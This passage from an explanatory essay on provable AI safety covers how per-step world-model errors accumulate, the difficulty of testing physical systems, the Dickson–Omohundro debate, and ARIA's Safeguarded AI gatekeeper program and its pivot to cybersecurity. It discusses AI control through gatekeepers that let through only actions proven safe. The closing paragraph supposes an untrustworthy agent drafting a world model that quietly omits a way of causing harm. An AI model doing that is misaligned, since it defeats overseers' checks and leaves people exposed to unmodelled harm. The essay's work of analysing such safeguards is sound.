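Such errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose that at every step the model's probability for any event is within δ of the true one. Over T steps, the total error in the probability of harm is at most

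T × δ

With an error of 0.1 percent per step, the bound reaches 100 percent after 1,000 steps, which makes the guarantee worthless. At ten steps per second, that takes 100 seconds. Real errors may partly cancel out, but the proof can't rely on that without further evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and also concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. Errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model learns from the results.

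Advocates want people to check what AI produces. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof writing scales up, and wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Experience with software suggests that such tools would help but not catch everything. Most of the AI-written specifications that Vempaty and colleagues tested failed at least one check.

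Testing a model of the physical world is also harder than testing a specification. A team can run a program and its specification on a million inputs overnight. To confirm with 95 percent confidence that a physical system fails in fewer than one in a million trials, the team needs about 3 million independent trials without a failure. At one trial per hour, that would take one machine 342 years. More machines or better simulations would shorten it, but someone has to validate the simulations too, and cheaper proofs don't reduce the work of running trials or validating simulations.

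Dickson also criticized a proposal by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro cited predictions that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he expected this to "open the floodgates" for safety applications. He was right about the theorem proving. Safety applications have followed mainly in software, where people could already write the specifications and models. Dickson had argued that AI would not greatly improve the models until it was too late, and the proofs of 2026 don't settle whether he was right.

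### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The best-known attempt to put the 2024 proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA that Dalrymple founded. Under its original plan, an AI system would propose an action, and a gatekeeper would let it through only with a guarantee that the action met the safety specification. The program was to demonstrate this in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, and so build support for using powerful AI only in this way.

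In November 2025, ARIA canceled an £18 million competition to fund a new organization that would train AI models for the gatekeeper plan. It moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

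ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

These reasons don't show that modeling the world failed, so the change only weakly supports Dickson. But the program now spends its new application money on systems with a much smaller q. As of autumn 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It would secure the connections between these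 systems without any proof about how the grid or the aircraft behave.

The earlier projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. In one of them, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. An agent can write proofs about such models, but it can't replace the people who know how the supply chain works in practice.

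The program runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will issue another call for applications beyond cybersecurity. Ammann also lists the plan's dependence on AI as unresolved. The assumption is that agents can do much of the work without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The proof checker rejects any false proof an untrustworthy agent writes, but a person has to notice if the agent drafts a world model that omits a way of causing harm.
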